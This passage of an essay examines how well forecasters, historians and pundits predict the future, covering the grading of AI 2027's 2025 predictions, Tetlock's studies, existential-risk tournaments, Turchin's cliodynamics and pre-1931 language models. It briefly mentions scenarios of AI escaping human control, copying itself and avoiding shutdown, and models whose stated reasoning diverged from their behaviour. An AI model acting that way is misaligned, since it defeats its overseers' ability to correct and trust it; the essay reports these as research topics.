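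The overall figure depends a good deal on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group sorted the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave 58 to 66%. Treating the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group considers this a worse guide. METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

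They had also revised the starting point for one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. When they wrote the scenario, METR hadn't yet published its experiment showing that programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 tools. AI Futures Project later explained that its estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high. Suppose they had thought the speed-up was 10% at the start of 2025, and now think it rose from nothing to 10% over the year. Measuring from the old starting point would then miss all of that year's progress. One of the graders told Second Thoughts, a blog that had reviewed the grading, that this correction was the main reason for the very low score on that measure.

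*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* does not look dishonest. Its headline result went against the forecasters, who were grading their own work, and they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction that an outsider could use to argue with them. But they chose the measures, weights and starting points after seeing the results, and each choice affected the score. It would be better if people with no stake in the outcome fixed the weights in advance. The forecasters also judged whether the story's descriptions had come true, and found most of them on pace. They conceded that one passage was easy because it was already true when they wrote it, and that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas they had imagined a lead of three to nine months. Another reader pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned", meaning that it has the goals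 its makers intended, until something goes seriously wrong.

The choice between 65% and 75% shifts the dates by about four to six months. In the story, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about December 2027 to May 2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to November 2028. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

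Accurate predictions for 2025 also lend only limited support to the rest of *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expect the same test scores can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests mean. The parts of *AI 2027* that frightened people, in which AI takes over its own development and then escapes human control, depend on what the tests mean.

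### Fiction as evidence

*AI 2027* was an attempt to predict what would happen, but a novelist or screenwriter has to interest an audience, and Yudkowsky warns against drawing conclusions about the real world from the result. Few people take a film about killer robots as a prediction, but they remember it as though it had happened, and it comes to mind as a real case would when they wonder what AI might do.

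Fiction is a biased sample, because writers leave out whatever makes a dull story. Kahneman's curriculum team took eight years to finish a textbook that nobody used. Projects very commonly end like this, but films are rarely made about them. Counting the films in which machines rebel therefore gives no base rate. A carefully worked-out novel may show that an idea isn't obviously incoherent, but even that is weak evidence, since a skilled writer can get readers to accept an impossible step, as Wells did with a time machine.

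Yudkowsky gives nearly the opposite advice about history. He thinks it moves people too little because they only read about it, and that they should try to read about past events as though they had lived through them. He once answered a mysterious question with an equally mysterious answer, and only later saw that he had repeated the mistake of the vitalists, who explained living things by a special life force. He had already read about the vitalists, but he thinks he probably wouldn't have repeated their mistake if he had felt their defeat as his own.

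His two pieces of advice are consistent, because history books describe events that happened and novels don't. He also sensibly suggests correcting for history books' bias toward rulers by remembering being a thousand peasants for every ruler. A forecaster who did this would remember very few inventions and many years that were much like the year before.

But vividness gives an event more weight without showing which lesson to draw from it. An irrelevant detail about boxcars was enough to sway Gilovich's students. Anthony Eden knew the 1930s first-hand, having been Britain's foreign secretary for part of the decade, but he still misjudged Nasser.

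## Whether historical knowledge makes forecasters more accurate

Eden was right about Hitler and wrong about Nasser, but neither case shows whether knowing history makes people better or worse at forecasting. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the accuracy of forecasts by people trained in history or literature with that of forecasts by similar people without that training.

The closest evidence comes from two kinds of study. In the first, psychologists scored forecasts by experts from several professions, including historians. This can show whether historians did better, but not why. In the second, psychologists ran experiments that taught people to look for past cases. Experiments can show cause and effect, but these lessons took less than an hour, and twenty years of reading could have quite a different effect.

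### Tetlock's experts

Between the mid-1980s and 2003, Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts made forecasts about both the regions they specialised in and regions they knew only from the news. Tetlock compared their forecasts with random guessing, the forecasts of students who had read a short briefing, and simple rules such as extending the latest trend.

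*Expert Political Judgment* reported that the average expert was roughly as accurate as random guessing. About 15% of the events that experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they had called certain did not. The experts were clearly more accurate than the students in the study, but they were hardly better in their own specialities than outside them. Some knowledge therefore helped, but knowing more than a serious newspaper reader brought almost no further benefit.

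Tetlock estimated that even the best forecasters predicted no more than about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Crude rules that extended the trend in each case predicted 25 to 30%, and formal statistical models predicted 47%. Extending a trend is a very simple form of historical reasoning, so his results support using the past to make forecasts, but they don't necessarily show that detailed historical knowledge helps.

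Experts' accuracy hardly depended on whether they were historians, economists, political scientists or journalists, and doctorates and years of experience made no difference. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a background in history helps, but it compares historians with people who also knew a lot about the recent past. An engineer who had never read any history might have done worse than all of them. The comparison also doesn't test the value of a literary education, because none of the professions represents one. Most of the questions were about governments and economies a few years ahead, and forecasting new technology may require different knowledge.

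The experts' style of thinking was a better guide to their accuracy. Tetlock divided styles using two labels from Isaiah Berlin, who took them from the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog might explain both the Soviet collapse and a currency crisis by the logic of free markets. A fox would combine several partial explanations and expect exceptions to each. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts between these extremes, and found that foxes were better calibrated and more accurate than hedgehogs, though still worse than the formal models.

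Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. Someone with one big theory can use specialist knowledge to explain away the evidence against it. Tetlock tried several ways of giving credit for bold predictions, in case foxes scored well mainly by avoiding them. These adjustments narrowed the gap between the two groups but didn't close it.

Studying history could make a person more or less inclined to explain everything with one theory. Someone who has read fifty biographies has seen many exceptions to general rules, while someone who has read Marx, or Henry Adams on acceleration, may come away with one law for everything. Dan Luu noticed much the same weakness in the futurists he scored. But neither Luu nor Tetlock assigned people a way of thinking, so the habits that make people foxes, who draw on many ideas, may also make them read widely.

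### An hour of training

Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, used experiments, so it could test cause and effect. He ran it with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, and it competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. In a talk published by the World Economic Forum (2015), a member of the project says that three things improved forecasts: a short lesson in probability, working in teams, and putting the best 2% of forecasters together in elite groups, whose members the project called superforecasters.

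Mellers and her colleagues reported on the first two years in 2014. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) then examined the training over all four years. Each year the volunteers chose which of 100 to 150 questions to forecast, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not. In the first year, one group learned to use reference classes, historical trends, averages of several estimates and mathematical models, and to watch for common biases. Another group learned to write scenarios, with instructions to question assumptions, identify the main causes and make the probabilities add up to 100%.

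Both groups beat the untrained forecasters, by 10% and 11%. The researchers then combined the two lessons, and the gain was 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The second-year gain was large for an hour of training. Trained forecasters had an average Brier score of about 0.17, compared with 0.195 for untrained forecasters, on a scale where lower is better and always saying 50% earns 0.25. A forecaster who always says 73%, and is right 73% of the time, would see a similar improvement by raising both figures to 78%.

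It's less clear that looking for past cases produced the gain, because the scenario lesson worked equally well in the first year. Trained forecasters also revised their answers more often, and in two of the four years this accounted for part of their advantage. The training may simply have made them work harder on each question.

In the fourth year, the trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles from the lesson they had used. These are some of the results:

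| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Powerful people and what they want | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| None | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Norms and procedures of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Reviewing past mistakes | 88 | 1.04 |

Using comparison classes was associated with the most accurate forecasts, but forecasters reported using them in only about 9% of their explanations. Like Seymour Fox, most didn't think of comparable cases unless prompted, even after being taught to.

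Several of the other principles resemble humanistic reasoning because they involve motives, customs and points of view. As a group, these showed no link with accuracy, and considering other perspectives was associated with worse forecasts. But the table can't show that any principle caused good or bad results. Reviewing mistakes has a very poor score because people usually do it after making one. Similarly, forecasters may have looked for other perspectives when a question confused them, and those who thought of comparison classes may have been better forecasters anyway.

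General knowledge seems to help forecasters, though being well informed about current affairs isn't the same as knowing history. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports that being well informed about the world correlated with accuracy about as strongly as IQ did. Superforecasters also had less information than intelligence analysts with access to secret reports, which suggests that how people use their knowledge matters a good deal.

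Chang and colleagues cite the invasion of Iraq as an example of forecasting without a base rate. In 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Only 8 of 194 countries, or about 4%, had or probably had nuclear weapons. Including chemical and biological weapons raised the share to 13%, and restricting the count to the Middle East raised it to 17%. There is no record that the analysts considered any such figure.

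Analysts who started from the 17% base rate would at least have had to justify their confidence. But Iraq wasn't a typical country, because it had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s. Anyone who knew this would have been right to go well above 17%. The historical details made the wrong answer more plausible, and a careful forecaster who used both the base rate and the details might still have ended up above 50%.

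### Forecasting AI

The Good Judgment Project mostly asked about politics and economics. A tournament for superforecasters and subject experts, held from June to October 2022, also asked about technology. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts, and hoped that the two groups would learn from each other. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements and very little convergence.

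The two groups later proved about equally accurate overall, but the experts underestimated AI by less. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
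| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters expected too much change in green technology, which is evidence against the idea that people used to thinking about the past expect too little change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about energy.

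Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock found the same thing twenty years earlier. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's and may have slightly outperformed the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm. However, many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-changing quantities, and assuming no change works well for those. It will work badly for a technology that is about to advance quickly.

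The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions were more or less worried about the long run. All the correlations were close to zero, so the short-range results don't yet support either side's view of extinction.

People have continued to underestimate how well AI systems will score on tests. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how well the best AI system would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the earlier leaders had solved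 one each and three between them. Still, the median forecast was about five years too late. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, somewhat overestimating progress in 2025.

### Sceptics and worriers

In spring 2023, the institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about the danger from AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

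The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Even the concerned group's change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their estimates changed so little.

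The sceptics and the concerned group also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

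According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics were "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Some of their reasons came from the history of technology. They pointed out that self-driving cars had been held up by many rare, difficult situations, that people grow attached to old tools, and that engineers usually underestimate how long a project will take, as Kahneman's curriculum team did. The concerned participants started from a different part of history, the extinction of many large mammals when humans reached new continents. As with Cortés and the steam engine, much depended on which past case people thought of first.

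Nobody assigned these starting points at random, so the study can't show exactly how much of the gap they caused. The participants' other answers do help separate disagreement about speed from disagreement about severity. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a large fall in well-being.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
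|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 to 1 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 to 1 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 to 1 |

Over a longer period, the gap between the groups falls from about 27 percentage points to 10 for the wider set of outcomes, which includes disasters short of extinction or permanent collapse. A longer period would remove most of the gap if the groups disagreed only about speed. But widening the set of outcomes had already cut the ratio between their forecasts from 167 to under 5. So the belief that things change slowly probably explains much of the disagreement about dates, while another large part of the gap comes from disagreement about whether AI would do limited or total damage.

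The groups also disagreed about how far to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments weight, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The best question the participants found that would resolve by 2030 was whether testers would discover dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

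### Historians who make predictions

People rarely judge historians' work by its predictions. A good historical theory does predict evidence that scholars have yet to find in archives or excavations. But historians rarely make definite predictions about the next ten years, so it's hard to know whether their understanding would make forecasts more accurate.

Peter Turchin is the best-known exception. He trained as a zoologist and once modeled beetle populations, and now applies similar mathematics to human societies, an approach he calls cliodynamics. In February 2010, he published a short letter in *Nature* predicting that political instability in the United States and western Europe would grow over the decade and peak around 2020.

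His first reason was a rough cycle in American unrest. TIME reports that, in data going back to 1780, he found turmoil peaking about every 50 years between 1870 and 1970, so another peak was due in about 2020. His second reason was a model of the pressures behind unrest. It calculates a political stress index by multiplying three quantities: how hard life is for ordinary people, how many ambitious members of the elite compete for too few positions, and how weak the state is, judged by its debts and how little people trust it. Because the model multiplies these quantities, moderate increases in all three produce a large increase in the index. If each rises by 20%, the index rises by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728).

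Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked Turchin's 2010 forecast against an international database of political events. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased dramatically in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. In 2020, huge protests broke out in America after a policeman killed George Floyd. Turchin had published a dated forecast ten years in advance, which most historians and technologists have not done.

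The success of Turchin's forecast is only modest evidence for his theory. If unrest rises in half of all decades anyway, a rise can at most double the odds that the theory is right, even if the theory implied that a rise was certain. Getting the peak year roughly right adds some further support. However, three peaks 50 years apart provide only two intervals, which is very little data from which to infer a cycle. Protest also grew in many other parts of the world during the 2010s, so the cause may have been something more general, such as smartphones. A stronger test would include countries for which the model had predicted calm, and someone other than Turchin would judge the results.

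In 2007, the political demographer Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council made forecasts about democracy for 2010 to 2020, using a simple statistical model and the United Nations' projections of countries' age structures. Age structure is unusually easy to project, because everyone who will be 20 in ten years is already 10. Cincotta (2021) judges that the forecasts did surprisingly well, but that they predicted too much liberalisation in a decade when democracy was mostly declining.

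Bret Devereaux, a historian of the ancient world, thinks cliodynamics goes wrong by removing historical data from its context. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021), he contrasts it with the physics of gases, which works because molecules, unlike people, are interchangeable. The conditions for a great steppe empire had existed for some two thousand years before Temujin (later Chinggis Khan) was born, but nobody had united the whole steppe. His main rival, Jamukha, wanted to preserve the old clan hierarchy, and Devereaux doubts he could have united it. Gunpowder and the Black Death seem to have travelled west on the roads the Mongols opened, so it mattered enormously that Temujin won rather than Jamukha. Devereaux says a law of history that misses such an event amounts to "our prediction is absolutely right unless it is completely wrong".

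Devereaux also doubts that the ancient data are good enough. Turchin claims he can measure an oversupply of elites in ancient Rome, but estimates of the population of Roman Italy range from about 5 million to 15 or 20 million. Historians have only one figure for the size of the top Roman property class, from 225 BC, and the writer who reported it may have miscalculated. A precise cycle found in such data probably comes from the assumptions used to fill the gaps. Garfinkel found the same problem in the population figures used as evidence for hyperbolic growth.

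This objection is strong against Turchin's ancient cycles but weaker against the forecast he made in 2010, since Americans have kept decent records of wages, debts and degrees. Individuals also matter less to whether that forecast comes true than they did to the history of the Mongol Empire. Demonstrations can become more common whoever organises them, but what they lead to may depend heavily on who is in charge. A forecaster could therefore accept Turchin's prediction of unrest and still not know whether it would end in reform or civil war.

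Devereaux's alternative hasn't passed a test either. He knows far more about the ancient world than Turchin does, and his claim about Jamukha is plausible, but nobody can check it. Tetlock and Mellers have tried to find out whether people can be good at this sort of judgement. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes their entry in a later government tournament on counterfactual forecasts, such as what would have happened if Hitler had been born a girl. Nobody can check such a forecast against real history. Forecasters can be tested on a computer simulation, which can be rerun, but skill at predicting a simulation may not carry over to the real past.

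### Readers who don't know what happened next

Hindsight makes it hard to test forecasting methods on the past. People today know that the second world war happened, so they can't estimate its probability using only what was known in 1930. A language model trained on nothing written after 1930 could make that estimate.

Telling an ordinary model to ignore part of what it learned in training doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting competitions. When an event had happened before a model's training ended, the researchers told the model to use only earlier information. Other events happened after training ended, so the model had no information about them. If the instruction had worked, the models would have been about equally accurate on both groups of questions, but their accuracy differed even when their written reasoning seemed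 to follow the instruction perfectly.

The alternative is to train each model only on text from before a fixed date, as He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. They describe the resulting accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how well a model can forecast without leaked answers. Other models have much earlier cutoffs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a model trained on texts from before 1931, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one whose training text stops just before the First World War.

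Language models trained only on text from before 1931 could help test whether historical knowledge improves forecasts, without a ten-year wait for results. Researchers could train one model on a broad library from that period and another on a library of the same size in which technical manuals and business reports replace the histories and novels. They could then ask both models for probabilities of events between 1931 and 1960 and compare their Brier scores. Nobody seems to have done this yet. A difference in scores would be evidence about what the books contain, but only indirect evidence about what reading them does for a person.

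Talkie's developers have tried a simpler measure. They took short descriptions of historical events and calculated the surprise of each from the probabilities the model gave its words. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprise of 3 bits, because −log₂(1/8) = 3, and the surprise of a description is the sum for all its words. According to the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, surprise increased after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But unfamiliar words raise the measure as well as unexpected events. A sentence about an astronaut will have high surprise even if the model gives space travel a high probability. To assess forecasts, it would be better to compare the probability of a statement with that of its opposite, in the same vocabulary.

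Models trained on old text also have trouble with dates. The historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. His account of the experiment, Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, quotes one reply that the president was Mr Buchanan, who left office in 1861. A model's forecast for the next ten years doesn't mean much if its starting year is unclear. Modern text can also get into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a model trained on London writing from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

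Breen suggests asking a model whose training data ends in 1911 how likely a world war is. Researchers could do this, but they would be choosing the question because they know the war happened. People in 1911 also worried about many things that never happened, and a fair test would have to include those. Researchers could take the questions from newspapers of the time before looking up the answers.

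## When learning is taken for authority

Nobody has shown that studying history makes people better at forecasting technology, but editors, officials and readers still ask learned people what AI will do, and often believe them. They can't check a forecast for 2050, so they judge the forecaster instead. This usually happens in stages:

1. A speaker makes a claim about the distant future.
2. Her listeners can't test the claim, so they look for signs that she knows a lot, such as a professorship, a confident manner or a well-told story about the printing press.
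3. Those who like what they hear quote her and invite her back.
4. New listeners notice how many people already defer to her, and take this as another sign that she is worth hearing.
5. The forecast comes due decades later, if ever, so she keeps her standing whether or not it is right.

A television weather forecaster wins attention in much the same way, but by the next evening her viewers know whether it rained.

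New listeners also tend to count the same evidence many times, because they can't tell whether a speaker's admirers judged her independently or followed one another. Suppose people admire 60% of good forecasters and 40% of bad ones. If ten listeners independently admired the speaker, the odds that she is good would rise about 58-fold (1.5¹⁰). If nine of them followed the first, the odds would rise only 1.5-fold.

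### Why people follow the admired

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explained this kind of deference in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) by distinguishing prestige from dominance. People submit to a dominant person out of fear, but they defer freely to a prestigious one because they want to learn from him. A young hunter gains by copying the best hunter in the camp. He may not be able to tell who that is, since finding large animals depends a lot on luck, but he can see whom the others watch, help and flatter.

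A learner also can't tell which of a great hunter's habits make him successful. It might be his bow, his tracking or his early nights, so the learner does best to copy everything, perhaps including the lucky charm. Henrich and Gil-White therefore expected people with prestige to have influence well outside the field where they earned that prestige.

Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, review the evidence researchers have gathered since. In one experiment, people designed virtual arrowheads for a computer hunting game and could copy the designs of four other players. At first they knew only how long the players had spent looking at each design, and they tended to copy the ones that had attracted attention. In the last of three hunting seasons they could also see the scores, but they still used attention about as much as the scores, although attention was unrelated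 to success in this game.

Outside the laboratory, it is less clear whether prestige goes to people with real skill. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men known as good hunters did better in tests of archery, strength with a bow and knowledge of animal calls. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, researchers found no significant link between a man's knowledge of medicinal plants and whether villagers thought him important for his personal qualities. Jiménez and Mesoudi think it is too early for a firm answer. They also warn that people can fake confidence, which listeners often take for competence.

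When a camp follows a bad hunter, it goes hungry and someone eventually notices the mistake, but people who follow a bad forecaster of the year 2075 get no comparable feedback.

### Fame and accuracy

Tetlock, in *The problem with punditry*, concludes from his twenty-year study that sceptics are closer to the truth than those who expect competition to make newspapers and television channels drop pundits who keep getting things wrong. The sceptics think the media care more about pleasing their audience, and that fame may even go with being wrong. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

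The effect seems to be modest. Tetlock (2005), in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that experts who weighed one side against the other were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and less well known (0.28). If we split the experts evenly into a more balanced and a less balanced group, a correlation of 0.28 would mean that about 59% of the less balanced group were better known than the median expert, compared with 41% of the more balanced group.

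These two figures connect fame with overconfidence only through a style of thinking. If there were no other connection, the correlation would be about 0.10 (0.37 × 0.28), which is too weak to help much in judging a particular pundit. Nicholas Kristof went further in a New York Times column quoted by Marquette University Law School, where he called fame the only consistent predictor of accuracy and said the famous did worse. He was wrong to call it the only one, because style of thinking also predicted accuracy.

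Tetlock thinks overconfidence and media attention influence each other, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek attention. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that an expert who wants to be on television shouldn't be diffident. He recalls that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of becoming president, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or more. When she lost, a 70% forecast received a Brier score of 0.49 and a 95% forecast received a worse score of 0.90.

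Most punditry can't be scored for accuracy because it makes no testable predictions. *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits* (2013) examined 32 hours of Australian political television from the months before two elections and found only 20 predictions that could have turned out false. Thirteen were right. If each was a yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 13% of the time.

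### Smith and Devereaux

In August 2022, American historians were arguing about whether their profession had become too absorbed in current politics. The economics blogger Noah Smith complained instead, in *On the wisdom of the historians*, that the public had come to treat historians as "a sort of priestly order" on the future of politics, much as it had once treated economists on prosperity. Economists had at least faced hard questions when their models failed in the financial crisis, but hardly anyone was asking historians to test their theories.

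Smith's main example was an essay by Bret Devereaux, an ancient historian who has criticised Turchin's cycles. Devereaux had compared the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 with seizures of power in Greek cities and drawn the lesson that "Would-be tyrants keep trying until they succeed." Smith took this for a prediction about Donald Trump, based on a theory of how politics works. He wanted somebody to search the historical record for features, visible in advance, that distinguish people who try again from people who give up. After all, Richard Nixon had resigned and left politics, and plenty of dictators have stepped down.

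Smith also borrowed the economist Paul Pfleiderer's complaint about "chameleon" models, whose makers call them thought experiments that need no testing and then apply them to the real world. Smith thought historians did the same when they said they only described the past and then wrote newspaper articles about its lessons. He concluded that readers should treat the articles as punditry until historians have some way of checking which lessons hold.

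Devereaux, in *New Acquisitions*, replied that Smith had mistaken a magazine essay for a research article. There were about 1,000 Greek city-states, and nobody can go through all their tyrants in 1,500 words. The writer describes one case in detail, the editor cuts words like "sometimes", and everybody assumes that the historian has considered the other cases. Smith also passed over the essay's warning about the risks of comparing such distant societies. And Nixon was a bad counterexample, because a Greek tyrant ruled outside the constitution and used violence to get and keep his power.

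Devereaux denied that he was predicting anything. He said historians argue that A once led to B, so now that A is happening again, B may follow. They give no probability because they think too much depends on unknown circumstances for any figure to be meaningful.

He also distrusted the statistical test that Smith wanted, because turning history into data means leaving most of it out. In a famous study of whether democracies fight each other, the United States counts as a democracy from 1776, despite slavery, but Britain counts only from 1832, though it already had an elected parliament. The War of 1812 therefore doesn't count as a war between democracies. Similarly, a map of all known battles makes the Mongolian steppe look peaceful, because hardly anyone there left written records.

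Devereaux is right about Nixon and the data. He is also right that a historian may know far more than fits in an essay, so an essay that mentions only one tyrant isn't evidence that its author has considered only one.

Smith is right that the sentence about tyrants is a forecast. A commenter under Devereaux's reply pointed out that Trump could declare himself King of Antarctica, but that nobody would bother to mention it. A historian who warns that something may happen is therefore claiming that it is probable enough to worry about, even without giving a number.

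Devereaux's defence also concedes, seemingly without his noticing, that the reader has to take on trust any evidence that doesn't fit into the essay. She can't distinguish an author who has weighed every known Greek tyrant from one who happens to remember Peisistratos, who seized Athens twice, lost it twice and kept it at the third attempt. Cylon, by contrast, tried once, failed and never ruled. A sentence such as "of the forty men we know to have failed at first, about half tried again" (the numbers are invented) would have fitted into the essay and told her much more than the lesson did. Devereaux could have published the full list on his blog.

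The vague wording also makes the forecast hard to score. Trump ran again, won the 2024 election and returned to office, so a reader who took the essay as a prediction that he would seek power again can count it as a success. But if the forecast was about tyranny, the result doesn't confirm it, because winning an election doesn't make anyone a tyrant by the definition Devereaux used to rule out Nixon.

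Turchin, in *On testing theories in history*, sides partly with each of them. He thinks historians needn't test theories themselves, because other people can do it with the evidence historians gather. When records are patchy, he would include how they survived in the analysis rather than give up. He admits that his group's first attempt to test a theory about religion and complex societies was flawed, and says they collected better data and tried again.

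But testing may not settle an argument quickly. Smith wrote that American slavery probably held back the development of modern capitalism. He then added an update on a new paper that found British regions with closer ties to the slave economy had industrialised slightly faster.

### Trespassing

Smith and Devereaux were both outside their fields. Devereaux was judging modern American politics, and Smith, who says he never studied history, was judging historians' methods. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, says experts trespass when they pass judgement in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or the skill to interpret it. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

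Ballantyne, a philosopher, calls a question hybridized when answering it requires several fields at once. Such questions are hard to answer without trespassing. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, requires geology, palaeontology and climate science. Forecasting whether AI will transform society requires knowing what the machines will be able to do, how firms and voters will respond, and how earlier upheavals went. Nobody is an expert in all of these, so everyone who makes a confident forecast is trespassing in at least one field.

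A trespasser might answer that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that her own evidence settles the matter, or that her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks trespassers rarely have good reason to believe any of these. Skills carry over best between similar tasks. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but the historians as a group beat the students because they asked what each witness had seen and wanted.

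This is decent evidence that training in history helps people read sources, and the skill might well carry over to reading an AI company's safety report. The skill is much less likely to help with forecasting the price of computing power in 2040. Trespassers also usually lack a record in the new field that would show whether their skills apply there. Ballantyne compares them to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without having studied it, and says we should ask to hear him play.

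Smith asks in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to draw the boundaries. Experts are mostly people whom other experts call experts, so a group can occupy a subject without knowing much about it. He calls this squatting and cites a school of economists who won Nobel Prizes for models that bore little resemblance to reality. Outsiders are sometimes right, too. Smith credits the writer Zeynep Tufekci with correcting the health authorities about masks early in the covid pandemic.

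Smith's examples are a good reason not to dismiss outsiders, but he writes knowing how they turned out, and he admits that the pandemic also produced many cranks. Ballantyne advises never trespassing alone. An answer deserves more confidence if a colleague from the other field has checked it, at least where checking is possible. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken suggests that experts speaking outside their field should qualify what they say if listeners might take it for expert testimony, as Satta (2022) reports in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*.

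### Technologists

People who build or finance technology win deference just as historians do. Westenberg, in *Why Are All the Smart People So Bad at History?*, accuses technologists, and the bloggers close to them, of using the past as a prop. She says they argue for redesigning democracy because Athens failed, without asking who could vote there. They also estimate the risk of nuclear war without having heard of Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. She faults their certainty more than their ignorance.

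Arkhipov is a good example, because knowing about him should change the estimate. If officers on a submarine could have started a nuclear war without an order from Moscow, the crisis was more dangerous than it would appear in a model of two calculating governments. But Westenberg doesn't name any of the technologists she has in mind, so her charge is also an untested generalisation, stated with a good deal of certainty. She adds that future disasters won't follow the rules of probability theory. But those rules are about how sure we should be, and they apply to messy events as much as to dice.

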